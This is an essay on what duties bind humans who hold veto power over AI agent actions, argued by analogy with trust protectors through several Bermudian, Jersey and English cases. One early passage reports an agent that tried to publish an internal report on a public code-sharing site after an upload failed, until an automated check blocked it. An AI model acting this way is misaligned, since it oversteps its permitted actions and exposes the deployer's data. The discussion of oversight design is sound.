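# What duties should bind humans who hold veto power over AI agent actions

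## Approving an AI agent's actions, and the trust protector as a comparison

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by acting on other systems. It edits files, queries databases or sends letters, and chooses each step based on the result of the last. Many agents must get a person's consent before taking certain actions. That person, the approver, can block an action but does not choose what the agent proposes. Lawyers call this kind of power a veto or a consent power. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent and usually employs the approver. An affected party is anyone whose interests the action affects, even if they have never dealt with the deployer.

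What the approver owes affected parties is an open question. Trust law addresses a similar question about protectors, who can block trustees' decisions, and its answers are useful for testing ideas about approvers.

### How an approval step works

The approval process differs little from product to product. According to the developer documentation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the program pauses when the model requests a tool and no earlier rule has already allowed or denied the request. A tool is anything an agent acts through, such as a command line or a file editor. The application can then show the approver the tool's name and its input, such as the exact command. The program stays paused until the approver answers, however long that takes. If the approver says yes, the tool runs; otherwise, the model receives a message explaining the refusal and may adjust its approach.

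So a refusal stops one proposed action but leaves the task open, and the agent's next attempt may be better or worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried instead to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked it. Claude was responding to a technical fault, not a human refusal, but an approver who refuses an action has the same reason to watch what the agent tries next.

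The deployer decides how much of an agent's work a person reviews. LangChain, which publishes a widely used framework for building agents, has the developer write a policy that lists the tools needing consent and the answers a reviewer may give for each. The developer can also add a condition so that only some uses of a tool pause for review, and the reviewer never sees the rest. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international report on managing the risks of agents, assume that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. They call for human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk and reversibility of the action. Singapore's official framework for agents, which they cite, lists four triggers for human review: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and boundaries that the user has set.

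Suppose a housing association, a non-profit landlord, has an agent review its rent accounts and tenancy files. Where the agent finds grounds, it proposes a notice ending the tenancy. No notice goes out until an employee approves it, and about 200 proposals arrive every day. The employee sees a summary of each case and the draft notice. If the employee refuses, the case goes back to the agent, which may then propose a repayment plan or the same notice on a different ground. An employee who did nothing else for seven and a half hours would have about two and a quarter minutes per household.

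The stakes look smaller, though they are not trivial, when a programmer approves the commands that a coding agent runs on the programmer's own computer. GitHub's Copilot agent asks for consent before it runs commands that can modify the system. GitHub points out that a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can do anything the user's account can do. That includes deleting files and sending code to other people's machines.

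This second scene is becoming less common. From 14 August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for new coding sessions on its individual and team plans, partly because human approvers in its test missed most of the dangerous commands. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that run a live service. The programmer in the example has kept manual approval on.

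### Refusing, directing, stopping and reviewing

A veto is easy to confuse with other kinds of control, but the differences affect what one can fairly ask of its holder.

Many leases give the landlord a veto by requiring the tenant to get consent before subletting, making improvements or keeping a pet. The landlord can block these actions but cannot require them. A power to direct goes further, because its holder can bring an action about. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 808*, if a trust deed gives someone other than the trustee a power to direct, the trustee must generally follow that person's directions. The exceptions are a direction that is manifestly contrary to the terms of the trust, and one that the trustee knows would be a serious breach of that person's own duty to the beneficiaries.

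Agent software tends to combine consent with direction. Besides yes and no, Anthropic lists the options of approving with changes, blocking while suggesting an alternative, and redirecting the agent with a new instruction. An employee of the housing association who rewrites a notice and then sends it has done more than consent, because the employee chose the final wording. Even a bare veto can become direction if its holder uses it stubbornly enough. In *Piedmont*, a 2021 trust case, the Royal Court of Jersey held that a protector who announces that only one particular decision will get consent is in effect trying to take the trustee's decision, which exceeds the protector's role. The court did encourage protectors to explain their concerns, rather than wait to be asked for a yes or no, so that the trustee could modify the proposal.

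An agent at an approval step waits for a person to act, whereas a running system that people have the power to stop carries on unless somebody intervenes. Bengio and colleagues use the word interruptibility for human operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, and they note that the European Union's AI Act requires a stop button or something like it for high-risk systems. An inattentive supervisor of a running system lets things happen by doing nothing, but an inattentive approver still has to press a key. Reviewing a batch of completed actions comes too late to prevent any of them, though it may lead to an apology or a corrected record.

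Approvers can also give up their power in advance by granting standing approval, which lets the agent take a whole class of actions without asking again. Anthropic explains that in its coding tool, a "don't ask again" for a shell command lasts permanently for that command in that project, while one for file edits lasts until the session ends. Some trust deeds similarly let a protector waive the need for consent, either in a single matter or generally.

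### Trusts and their protectors

In a trust, a settlor transfers property to a trustee, who becomes its legal owner but must manage it for the beneficiaries. In a discretionary trust, the kind most relevant here, the trustee also chooses which beneficiaries receive something, how much and when. Parents might put a company's shares in trust for their descendants and let the trustee judge, decades later, which grandchild needs money for a house.

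Morley and Sitkoff (2018) recount in *Making Directed Trusts Work* that trust law developed for centuries on the assumption that the trustee would hold all the powers to run the trust. Settlors have increasingly given some of those powers to a person who is not a trustee, sometimes called a protector.

Protectors became common in offshore trusts from the mid to late 1980s. Briggs and Richards (2026) explain why in *A and 6 others v C and 13 others*, a judgment of the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from Bermuda among other places. A settlor who sets up a trust at home can choose trustees who know the family, such as relatives, friends or a longstanding adviser. A settlor who sets one up in Bermuda or Jersey usually has no personal connection there, and the trustee will be a local trust company that rarely knows the family well. Appointing a protector makes up for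 this by giving someone closer to the family a say over the trustee's larger decisions. The protector can also carry messages between the family and the trustee. The title has no fixed legal meaning. Some protectors can replace trustees or block changes to the class of beneficiaries, and most can veto payments of capital.

The family in that case followed the pattern closely. Its trusts dated from the 1950s onwards. In 1989 and 1990 Bermudian companies replaced many of the English trustees, and the new trustees were "relatively unknown to, and physically distant from" the beneficiaries in England. By about early 1991 the family and its advisers were considering protectors, and over the following years a scheme called Operation Protector introduced them in nearly all the trusts. The trustees then needed the protectors' prior written consent to pay out capital, or to sell or vote the shares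 in an important company, but ran everything else themselves. In 2017 the trustees produced a plan to divide property worth some billions of pounds between two branches of the family, starting from a split of two thirds to one third. The protectors thought the division unfair and indicated that they would probably refuse consent. In the litigation that followed, the Privy Council held in March 2026 that the protectors could refuse a plan that the trustees were lawfully entitled to adopt.

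The protectors in this case were two Jersey companies, which were paid for the work. The office may have grown out of personal closeness, but professionals often fill it. In that respect, it is more like the housing association employee's job than the usual picture of the protector as a trusted family friend suggests.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The agent corresponds to the trustee, since it proposes actions and carries them out if the approver consents. The approver corresponds to the protector. The deployer, like a settlor, set up the arrangement and decided which actions need consent, and the affected parties bear the consequences.

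| Trust | Housing association | Programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Settlor | The association | The programmer, or an employer |
| Trustee | The agent that proposes notices | The coding agent |
| Protector | The employee who approves | The programmer |
| Beneficiaries | The tenant and the tenant's household, among others | The programmer first, then anyone the code reaches |

Offshore trust deeds typically list the decisions that need a protector's consent but do not specify how the protector should decide, so Briggs and Richards had to work out what followed from that omission. Approval software has the same gap. A developer using LangChain sets which answers the reviewer may give, but the software does not include grounds for choosing among them. A deployer can put such grounds in a staff manual, but there has to be a default if it does not.

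The comparison is weakest where it puts the AI agent in the trustee's place. A trustee is a legal person with its own duties, so if a protector approves an improper payment, the beneficiaries can still sue the trustee. Because an AI agent is not a legal person and has no legal duties, a tenant who receives a wrongful notice can seek redress only from the association or, conceivably, from the employee, who may well be the only person to have seen the case before the notice went out. This could be a reason to expect more of approvers than of protectors, or equally a reason to hold the deployer responsible instead, since it chose to use an agent.

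The two arrangements also differ in who benefits. A settlor ordinarily gives up property for the benefit of others. The housing association deployed its agent for its own benefit rather than that of the tenants in arrears. It stands to recover a flat and stop losing rent, and it pays the approver's wages. For-profit deployers have an even more obvious interest.

A protector also knows, at least roughly, whose interests are at stake. The 1951 deed that the Privy Council used as its example named six beneficiaries and also covered their spouses and descendants. The housing employee, by contrast, sees only one tenant's name on the draft notice. The file may not mention the children in the flat, and it is unlikely to mention the family at the top of the waiting list, whose interests conflict with the tenant's. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish such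 people from both whoever delegates a task to an agent and the operator who approves its actions. They argue that affected people may have done neither and so need their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy.

The biggest difference is the number of decisions. Consent requirements in the Bermudian trusts covered a few kinds of particularly important decision. In *Piedmont* the trustees began consulting in late 2018, made proposals in November 2019, met resistance from the protector and obtained consent only to a new version in early 2021. By Anthropic's account, coding agents ask developers for "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. Each can require a lot of reading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists the agent's reasoning, its plans, the tools it selects and the content it produces, all arriving faster than a person can meaningfully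 review. Someone with two minutes to decide may be unable to fulfil a duty that is reasonable for someone with a year and a team of lawyers.

In the programmer's case, one person fills nearly all the roles. Mitchell and colleagues remark that an agent's user is now often its overseer too, and here the user is also the main person affected. It would be odd to say that programmers owe themselves a duty of loyalty. But if one of the commands sends faulty code to a project that others rely on, it also affects those people, who had no say in the matter.

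One view of what an approver owes the people a proposed action would affect is that the approver is a fiduciary, someone who has undertaken to act for others and must put their interests first within that role. The housing employee would have to consider each notice with the tenant's interests in view, and could not let the association's rent figures or the employee's own standing with a manager decide the matter. The rival view is that the approver holds a personal discretion, much as a landlord does when a tenant asks to keep a pet. The employee could then consent or refuse for any honest reason within the terms of the power, and would owe the tenant no particular consideration.

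## Fiduciary duty or personal discretion: how the law tells them apart

A consent requirement in a trust deed can create either a fiduciary power or a personal one, often with the same wording. The two differ in whether the holder must consider using the power, whose interests count, and which uses a court will refuse to recognise.

### What each kind of power demands

Someone with a fiduciary power has to consider each request from the trustee. They need not agree to it, but they may not ignore it. They must decide solely in the interests of the people they act for. In a 2025 judgment discussed in CMS's *Secret commissions*, the UK Supreme Court held that a fiduciary "acts for and only for another".

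Briggs and Richards write that a fiduciary protector may not profit from the position or let their own interests, or those of an outsider such as the settlor, compete with the beneficiaries' interests. They add that the protector must follow the proper purpose rule, which confines a power to the ends for which the settlor gave it. Macfarlanes' *The role of the protector* explains that courts identify those ends from objective evidence of what the settlor intended when creating the power.

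The holder of a personal power need never use it or explain why not. Holders who do use it may generally choose as they please, but they must be honest and keep within its terms. They must also avoid what lawyers call fraud on a power, which means using the power for an end outside its purpose, even without deceit. Suppose a widow may choose which of her late husband's children receives a fund, and she picks the son who has promised to pass half of it back to her. She was entitled to choose that son and lied to nobody, but she committed fraud on the power because her husband gave it to her to benefit the children and she used it to benefit herself.

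English law has traditionally treated a fraud on a power, meaning its use for an improper purpose, as void, so the decision never took effect. If a fiduciary acts for a proper purpose but breaches the duty to think the matter through, the decision is only voidable, which means it stands until a court sets it aside. Striking down a veto does not supply the missing consent, so somebody, usually the court, still has to decide what happens next.

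A holder of either kind of power therefore must not act out of spite or corruption. The biggest difference is that an honest holder who gives a request no thought breaches the most basic duty if the power is fiduciary, but does nothing wrong if it is personal.

### How judges have classified vetoes

People who were not trustees held fiduciary powers over trusts well before protectors became common. Briggs and Richards cite the example of *Vestey's Executors v IRC*, a 1949 British tax case involving a trust in which non-trustees could direct or control the trustees and had to do so as fiduciaries.

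In *Rawcliffe v Steele*, decided by the Isle of Man's appeal court in the 1990s, the trustee needed a protector's consent to use several crucial powers, which gave the protector a veto. The trust could not function without a protector, and the court held that it could appoint one, just as it could appoint a trustee. The kind of power mattered because a personal power ordinarily belongs to the individual the settlor chose, and a court has little reason to give it to a stranger. One judge, Hegarty, thought the settlor had obviously intended the protector to give the trustee's proposals proper consideration, including how far the trustee had enquired, how it had selected the beneficiaries and what the trust was for. Another, Smith, held that the protector must consider the powers in good faith and from the beneficiaries' point of view.

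Smith's reasoning relied on the protector's importance to the running of the trust, but importance alone does not make a protector a fiduciary. The protector in *JSC Mezhdunarodniy Promyshlenniy Bank and Another v Sergei Viktorovich Pugachev and Others* (Birss, 2017) was very important to the trusts but was not a fiduciary. Sergei Pugachev had founded a Russian bank, Mezhprom, which collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis. The bank and its liquidator claimed that he owed them more than a billion dollars. From 2011 he had arranged for five New Zealand trusts to hold valuable property, including Old Battersea House in London, which he had bought for £12 million. Pugachev, his partner and his children were among the beneficiaries, and he was also the first protector.

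According to Macfarlanes' *Is it a sham?*, he could veto payments of income or capital, investments, the removal of beneficiaries and changes to the deeds, and could dismiss the trustees with or without cause. If these powers were fiduciary, he had to use them for all the beneficiaries and had probably given the property away, but if they were personal, the creditors could argue that the property was still his.

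Birss held that no general rule makes a protector a fiduciary, and that it depends on the deed. He found the powers in this case "purely personal", according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *English High Court finds settlor retained beneficial ownership* (2017). Nothing in the deeds required Pugachev to consider the other beneficiaries, so he could block every payment to them, replace any trustee who resisted and keep the whole fund for himself. A clause about "disability" supported this finding. If a court ordered Pugachev to do something against his will, he would stop being protector and his son Victor would take over. Birss doubted that anyone would need such a clause if the protector could act only in the beneficiaries' interests. He held that the trustees were in effect holding everything for Pugachev, so his creditors could reach it. He added that if he was wrong about the powers,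 the trusts were shams, because Pugachev had never meant to give up control.

This is a first-instance decision on extreme facts, but one point in it is useful more widely. According to Collas Crill's *Illusory trusts and sham trusts*, Birss noted that the result might have been different if a third party had held the powers. Macfarlanes concludes that the same power may be personal when held by a protector who stands to gain and fiduciary when held by one who does not. Approval software gives the housing employee and the programmer much the same choice between yes and no, but on this reasoning we can infer very little from that similarity about what either of them owes to anyone.

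### A deed that excluded fiduciary duty

If the deed alone determines whether a protector owes a fiduciary duty, a settlor should be able to exclude that duty by saying so in the deed. The deed of a Bermudian trust with assets of about US$1 billion contained such a clause, and the case that followed shows how much effect it has.

After a reorganisation in 2002, one beneficiary stood to receive 35 per cent of the fund. The principal beneficiary, who had the interest in the other 65 per cent, became the protector. Under clause 9.2 nobody was entitled to accounts or other information about the trust, except where the trustees decided otherwise with the protector's prior written consent. Under clause 28 the protector owed no fiduciary duty to anyone and was liable only for fraud or dishonesty.

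In October 2009 the beneficiary with the smaller share asked the trustees for documents. After nearly two years of correspondence, the trustees' solicitors replied that the trustees could release nothing unless the protector agreed. The protector was willing to release only a copy of the trust deed, on certain conditions. The beneficiary went to court in December 2011.

The Chief Justice heard the case first, in the Supreme Court of Bermuda's *Re an Application for Information About a Trust*. He described the veto as a non-fiduciary power that nobody could challenge unless the protector had been fraudulent or dishonest. He accepted that the clauses were valid but found an implicit requirement that the protector have regard to the beneficiaries' interests. He concluded that the arrangement for controlling information had broken down and ordered the trustees to disclose the accounts and related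 documents.

On appeal, the protector's counsel argued that a court which finds such an arrangement valid should respect it. He also argued that someone with 65 per cent of the fund could be expected to monitor the trustees, which would also protect the other 35 per cent. But he accepted that the protector had to use the veto for a proper purpose and not irrationally. The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in November 2013, and Evans (2014), in *In the matter of an Application for Information about a Trust*, gave its reasons. The protector had to use the veto "in the interests of the Trust and of its beneficiaries", despite clause 28 and despite being a beneficiary too. A protector with a stake in the fund could not refuse where a protector without one would have had no justification for refusing. The protector had given no reasons, and the refusal appeared unrelated to the proper running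 of the trust.

Evans added in a postscript that the trustees had been wrong if they had simply passed the request along. They had to decide for themselves whether to release the documents and, if they were in favour, ask the protector for consent. The protector was under the same constraints as the trustees when answering.

Clause 28 probably still prevented beneficiaries from suing an honest protector personally for losses caused by a refusal, but the court could override the refusal itself. Evans reached this result by assuming that the settlor had meant to create a valid trust. He relied on an English judge, Millett, who wrote in 1997 that there is no trust if the beneficiaries have no rights they can enforce. Beneficiaries can enforce little without seeing the accounts, so the reasoning is strongest where a veto would keep them from holding the trustees to account. It would be harder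 to extend to a veto over, say, the sale of a painting.

The outcome looks odd beside *Pugachev*. The Bermudian deed expressly excluded fiduciary duty, yet the protector had to act for the beneficiaries, while Pugachev was free to act selfishly under deeds in which Birss found no restriction either way. But both courts refused to allow a genuine trust to coexist with an unaccountable veto held by a self-interested person. The Bermudian judges were dealing with a beneficiary who wanted the trust enforced, so they read the veto in a way that preserved the trust. In London, creditors wanted to show that there was no real gift, and Birss agreed with them.

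### The American default

Some American states have answered the question by statute. Under section 8 of the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2017), a model law for states to adopt, a "trust director" has the same fiduciary duty and liability as a trustee in a like position and under similar circumstances. A trust director is anyone, whatever their title in the deed, who has a power over the trust under its terms and can use it while not serving as a trustee. This definition can include someone who holds a veto. The duty covers "exercise or nonexercise" of the power, so a director can breach it by never answering a request as well as by answering badly. The Vermont General Assembly's *Duty and liability of trust director* adopts the rule in nearly identical words, and the Utah Legislature amended part of its own version in 2026.

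Morley and Sitkoff, who led the drafting, describe the approach as applying the law of trusteeship to whoever holds a trustee's powers. A deed may reduce a director's duty only as far as it could reduce a trustee's. Sweeping language like that of the Bermudian clause 28 would therefore be subject to the same minimum duty that protects beneficiaries against trustees.

Several of the Act's exceptions cover people dealing with what is, in substance, their own property. The Act does not apply to a settlor's power over a trust that the settlor can still revoke, or to a beneficiary's power to the extent that it affects the beneficiary's own interest. Morley and Sitkoff point out that some earlier statutes, including Delaware's, lacked such exceptions and, if read literally, would have made a settlor a fiduciary over money the settlor could take back at any time. The Act also excludes powers to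 appoint or remove trustees, personal powers to choose who receives trust property, and certain powers that must be personal for tax reasons.

Health professionals acting in their professional capacity have no duty under the Act unless the deed provides otherwise. This would cover a doctor whom the deed asks to judge whether a beneficiary can still manage money. Directors are responsible for how they use their own powers, but they do not have to monitor the trustee or warn the beneficiaries that they would have acted differently from the trustee.

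Some states do not take this approach and allow a director to be a non-fiduciary. For those states, ACTEC Foundation's *Directed Trusts Laws and Related Uniformed Acts* raises the question of whom a beneficiary can turn to if the trustee is also excused for following the director's instructions. With an AI agent, this gap in accountability exists from the start because the agent owes nobody any legal duties.

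### The argument that approvers are fiduciaries

None of this law was written with AI agents in mind, so anyone who wants to treat approvers as fiduciaries has to argue from the features that make other people fiduciaries. Boine (2023), in *Fiduciary Principles in AI*, starts from four features that the legal scholar Tamar Frankel found in all fiduciary relationships. Fiduciaries offer a useful service that usually takes expertise, and they need property or power in order to provide it. Handing over that property or power puts other people at risk, and those people would find it too costly to monitor the fiduciary. Boine applies the idea to companies that deploy AI systems. Adapted to approvers, the argument runs:

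1. The approver has power over other people's interests.
2. The approver has discretion in using it.
3. Those people cannot protect themselves against its misuse.
4. They rely on the approver to use it well.
5. Someone in that position is a fiduciary for the people affected.

The housing employee has power over the tenant's interests, because no notice goes out until the employee agrees. The judges in *Rawcliffe* treated a protector's veto as fiduciary even though it too was only a power to block. The employee's veto can therefore count even if, as a sceptic might say, it can never leave the tenant worse off than the agent's own proposal would. A more serious difficulty is that many people have power over others. A landlord who can forbid a dog has power over the tenant's happiness, but nobody thinks the landlord is the tenant's fiduciary. The first premise is true, but it can't establish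 a fiduciary duty without the other premises.

It is less certain that the employee has discretion. Suppose the association's manual requires approval whenever the arrears exceed eight weeks' rent and the file contains two warning letters. An employee who follows it only checks facts. Defenders of the argument can reply that software could have applied a rule this complete, so the association presumably kept a person in the process because some cases do not fit the rule. That is often right. But where the manual does settle every case, the second premise is true of whoever wrote the manual, not of the employee.

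The tenant never sees the proposal and cannot watch the employee work, so self-protection beforehand is not possible. But the tenant can contest the notice afterwards, and the law also protects outsiders in ways other than loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes how agency law treats human agents, such as someone who buys goods for a client. The agent owes loyalty to the client, in a relationship both agreed to. The seller is protected in other ways, including by rules about disclosing who the client is, so that the seller can decide whether to do business. Those rules suit people who are free to walk away, but a tenant facing eviction is not free to do so, and the family on the waiting list is not party to any transaction. Some tenants will also leave when the notice arrives rather than contest it in court. These are good reasons to give affected parties some protection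 before the action happens, but they do not show that the protection has to be a duty of loyalty.

Reliance is the weakest of the four premises, because it may not be enough to create a fiduciary duty, and such a duty can exist without it. Many tenants will not know that the employee exists, so they can hardly rely on that person. The association could change that by announcing that a member of staff checks every notice, but even actual trust may not be enough. The Supreme Court's 2025 case, *Hopcraft v Close Brothers*, concerned car dealers who arranged finance for their customers. According to the barristers' chambers One Essex Court, two of whose members acted for the lender, the court held that the dealers did not become fiduciaries merely because customers trusted them or because they had promised to recommend the best available deal. A protector, by contrast, can owe duties to grandchildren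 who are not yet born and so rely on nobody.

### Loyalty that nobody promised

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion does not follow automatically, because in English law people become fiduciaries by taking on the role. Under the test in the UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft v Close Bros Ltd* (2025), a person must consciously assume responsibility for managing another's property or affairs exclusively on the other's behalf. They must also know, or ought to appreciate, that this brings an expectation of single-minded loyalty. Briggs and Richards cite the case for the view that equity, the body of law from which trusts come, treats these duties as "voluntarily undertaken" by anyone who accepts a fiduciary role, rather than imposing them.

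The judges in *Hopcraft* gave everyday examples of people who advise others without becoming fiduciaries, including a wine waiter who suggests a bottle and a shop assistant who recommends a product, as Skadden's *UK Supreme Court Clarifies Rules on Fiduciaries, Bribery and Disclosure* (2025) recounts. The UK Supreme Court's *Press summary* adds that a court cannot readily infer that someone has promised loyalty when they have an apparent financial interest in the deal going through. A housing association has an obvious financial interest in recovering a flat from a tenant who does not pay. Its employee has agreed to work for the association and, as far as the tenant can tell, has made the tenant no promises.

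Supporters of the fiduciary view can partly answer this. A court can infer an undertaking from a person's conduct, even if nothing is in writing, and under the phrase "ought to appreciate", failing to notice the obvious is no defence. If an association recruited approvers as "the tenant's safeguard" and trained them to ask what each household stands to lose, they would find it harder to deny having undertaken anything. The word "exclusively" remains an obstacle, because the employee is still handling the association's affairs rather than the tenant's.

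Legislators could also follow the American model and attach duties to the power itself. This would depart less from the idea of voluntary undertaking than it appears, because the Uniform Directed Trust Act also applies the rules on accepting a trusteeship to trust directors, so a director has at least agreed to hold the office. A statute on AI approvers could likewise set out the duties in advance and bind anyone who takes the job.

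English courts might also decline to apply the test mechanically. Clover Alcolea (2025), in *UK Supreme Court on Fiduciaries (Again)*, reads *Hopcraft* as a turn towards deciding who is a fiduciary by analogy. The question would then be whether an approver is more like a protector or a shop assistant. The approver's veto resembles a protector's, but like a shop assistant, the approver is paid, works for an employer and has made no promise to the person on the other side of the transaction.

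### The landlord's freedom

The best authority for the view that approvers have a personal discretion is a passage by Briggs and Richards on consent requirements in general. They write that if A needs B's consent before doing something, the requirement alone places B "under no constraint at all", except perhaps a duty of good faith. Their example is the landlord whose consent a tenant needs. A statute or the lease may forbid the landlord to refuse unreasonably, but the law does not generally imply such a limit.

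They also warn against treating silence as an oversight. In their view, most apparent gaps in a carefully drafted document are deliberate, and a settlor may prefer to trust the good sense of the people appointed rather than bind them with rules. This argument is strong when applied to approval software. A deployer that sets up an approval step, decides which tools need consent and writes nothing about duties to affected parties most probably did not mean to create any. An approver could reasonably conclude that they must be honest and stay within the terms of the power, and that nobody outside the organisation can ask for more.

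But the judgment did not decide whether a veto holder is a fiduciary when the deed does not specify. All the parties agreed that the protectors were fiduciaries, while accepting that some protectors may not be, and they disputed only the scope of a fiduciary's veto. The landlord passage describes what a consent requirement does by itself, and the passage on voluntary undertakings describes what comes with a fiduciary role. Neither gives a test for when a person moves from the first position to the second, so the judgment cannot settle whether approvers are fiduciaries.

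The landlord is also a poor match for an employee. A landlord's veto protects the landlord's own building, so we accept that it may serve the landlord's tastes. The housing employee's veto can't properly serve the employee's tastes, because the employee owns no flats. If the discretion belongs to anyone personally, it belongs to the association. Personal vetoes make more sense in family trusts, but even there Macfarlanes advises caution. The firm found that some families reacted to the 2026 judgment by wanting to make their protectors' powers personal. It warns that in most cases this would replace one problem with a worse one, because there may be nothing anyone can do about a protector who uses the power improperly.

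A position between the two views is possible. Briggs and Richards note that paid, professional protectors are likely to owe a duty of reasonable care and skill, which is separate from loyalty. Boine draws the same distinction. Care mostly concerns competence and avoiding harm, whereas loyalty concerns whose interests a person has at heart. For example, a doctor paid by a surgeon's insurer to examine a claimant could owe the claimant a careful examination without being on the claimant's side. An approver could similarly owe a duty of care without a duty of loyalty.

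### The housing employee and the programmer

Suppose the housing employee sees that a draft notice names a neighbour who once reported them for noise, and approves it out of revenge. This is improper whether the veto is a fiduciary or a personal power, because the association granted it to keep wrongful notices from going out, and revenge is outside that purpose.

Now suppose the employee bears no one ill will but approves all 200 notices before lunch without opening a file. On the fiduciary view this is a clear breach, because the employee considered nobody's case. On the personal view the tenants have no complaint, because the holder of a personal power need not consider using it, and the employee was not dishonest unless they claimed to have read the files. The association might discipline the employee, but that is between the two of them. It is hard to accept that tenants whose homes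 were at stake have no complaint of their own, when the approval step was the only point at which a person might have noticed a mistake. This is the worst case for the personal view, and it may also be common when a reviewer has only two minutes for each household.

The fiduciary view is also too strict in some cases. Suppose a tenant has paid nothing for a year, two repayment plans have failed and the notice is correct in every detail. Eviction is almost never in a tenant's interests, so an employee who owed the tenant single-minded loyalty would have to refuse it. No housing association could work like that, and it would be unfair to the families waiting for a flat. Briggs and Richards hold that a protector's duty depends on the job, so a protector may approve a payment to one beneficiary at the expense of others on its merits. By the same reasoning, the employee's duty might run to current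 and future tenants together. That would allow some evictions, but it would still leave out the association's own interest in the rent. The tenant can plausibly claim that the employee should consider the case honestly and carefully, but full loyalty seems too much to ask.

The programmer's case is easier. If the coding agent proposes to delete a folder of the programmer's own photographs and the programmer agrees on a whim, nobody else has been wronged. The American exception for beneficiaries dealing with their own interests fits this case closely. *Pugachev* also fits, in a way. Pugachev set up the arrangement, held the veto and stood to benefit, and Birss concluded that he had never really stopped being the owner. That conclusion badly hurt Pugachev, who was trying to keep a house from his creditors, but it accurately describes the programmer, who owns the computer.

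When the agent proposes to send code to a project that other people use, the programmer has those people to consider as well. They cannot expect the programmer to put their interests first, since the programmer never undertook to act for them and may not know who they are. The programmer does owe them honesty, and so must not approve a change that he or she knows to be sabotaged. The ordinary law of negligence and any terms the project sets for its contributors determine whether the programmer also owes them care, and holding a veto over the agent does not change what either requires.

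## Lawfulness or merits: what an approver may take into account

An employee who wants to consider each notice honestly and carefully still has to know what to consider. They could ask only whether the association is entitled to evict the tenant, or also whether it should. Trust lawyers have argued over the same choice for protectors, and the Privy Council settled it in its 2026 judgment on the Bermudian trusts.

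### The Narrow Role and the Wider Role

Briggs and Richards quote the definitions from a question that the trustees in that case put to a Bermudian court in January 2021. Under the Narrow Role, protectors check whether a proposal is one "which a reasonable body of properly informed trustees is entitled to undertake". If it is, they must consent. Under the Wider Role, protectors make an independent decision, taking relevant matters into account and ignoring irrelevant ones. Passing the narrow check counts in a proposal's favour, but they may still refuse it.

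The narrow check covers more than whether the law forbids a decision. Gloster (2023), in *In the Matter of the X Trusts*, the leading judgment in Bermuda's Court of Appeal, lists the defects that justify refusal: the decision is unreasonable, the process behind it was improper, or the trustees overlooked something relevant. Suppose trustees decide to give most of a fund to one grandchild. A protector in the Narrow Role can refuse if the trustees never found out that another grandchild was seriously ill. If they knew about the illness and weighed it, they have probably acted properly, and the protector has to approve the decision even if he or she would have chosen differently.

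Judges apply the same test when trustees ask a court to "bless" a major decision. The court's blessing protects the trustees from later claims that they breached their duty. The judge decides only whether the trustees could properly divide the money as they propose, not how it should be divided. Critics of the Narrow Role therefore ask what such a protector offers that a court does not. Cooper (2021), in *Protectors Powers The Siren Song of the Narrower View*, recounts that the first Bermudian judge accepted the answer that a protector is cheaper and quicker.

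### A plan that a court had already blessed

The dispute covered 73 trusts. English law governed 51 of them, Bermudian law 21 and Jersey law one. The trustees planned to give about two thirds of the property to the family of the founder's son (the A branch) and about one third to the family of the founder's daughter (the B branch).

In June 2020 the trustees asked the court to bless the plan in outline. The protectors were unsure whether the division could later be undone. They worried that the family's shares in its company might lose value without agreements on voting and on a right of first refusal before any sale to outsiders. They also thought the split was unfair. None of these concerns was about whether the trustees had the power to divide the property.

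The court blessed the outline in October 2020. The judge, Kawaley, recalled in the Supreme Court of Bermuda's *In the Matter of the X Trusts* (2021) that he had considered an unequal division rational, although he could see why the B branch found it inequitable. The protectors' role was therefore decisive, because they had little left to object to if they could ask only what the court had asked. The A branch argued for the Narrow Role and the B branch for the Wider Role. The trustees and protectors were officially neutral, though Gloster observed that the protectors' arguments effectively supported the B branch.

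### Why the Bermudian courts chose the Narrow Role

Kawaley accepted that the consent clauses, read literally, created a veto. But he thought the deeds as a whole gave the real decisions to the trustees and only a supporting role to the protectors. The protectors could waive the consent requirement, and if they disagreed among themselves, the trustees could go ahead without their consent. Most of the deeds also didn't promise to cover the protectors' liabilities, and professionals usually want such an indemnity before they take on major decisions. Most of the textbooks he consulted described a protector as a watchdog over the trustees.

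He denied that this made protectors a rubber stamp. They could suggest alternatives and give the trustees their views on a plan's merits, and the trustees would have good reason to listen, if only to avoid the expense of going to court. He added that protectors could still refuse if they felt strongly that a plan was seriously misconceived. That is hard to reconcile with a duty to consent to every reasonable plan, unless "seriously misconceived" means unreasonable.

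The Court of Appeal agreed with him in February 2023. Gloster mainly worried that a protector who could judge the merits would end up running the trust. She imagined trustees who want to pay capital to one beneficiary, M, and protectors who think that another, N, should receive something too. Both views are reasonable, but the protectors refuse consent, so nobody receives anything. In her view, the protectors have in effect made that decision.

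In another of her examples, a settlor believed that university would be wasted on a young woman and wanted her to receive no capital until she married. After considering the settlor's views and her past irresponsibility, the trustees decided to pay for her degree. Gloster found it very surprising that a protector could stop them. The example is less persuasive than it seems, because a fiduciary protector serves the beneficiaries, not the settlor. A protector who refused just because the settlor disapproved would be in breach of duty under the Wider Role too.

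She also had practical objections. Under the Wider Role, the trustees would consult the family, take advice and decide, and the protectors would then repeat much of that process, perhaps days before a shareholders' vote. If the two disagreed, nobody would know in advance which refusals could be challenged, whereas the Narrow Role has one test that everybody knows. Clarke, the court's president, agreed that the narrow division of work was "simple, clear, efficient and complementary".

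### The Jersey court's answer in *Piedmont*

Three weeks after Kawaley's judgment, Jersey's Royal Court circulated a draft that reached the opposite conclusion. Nobody had told the court about the Bermudian case. When one of the lawyers pointed it out, the court considered Kawaley's reasons in a postscript and kept to its view.

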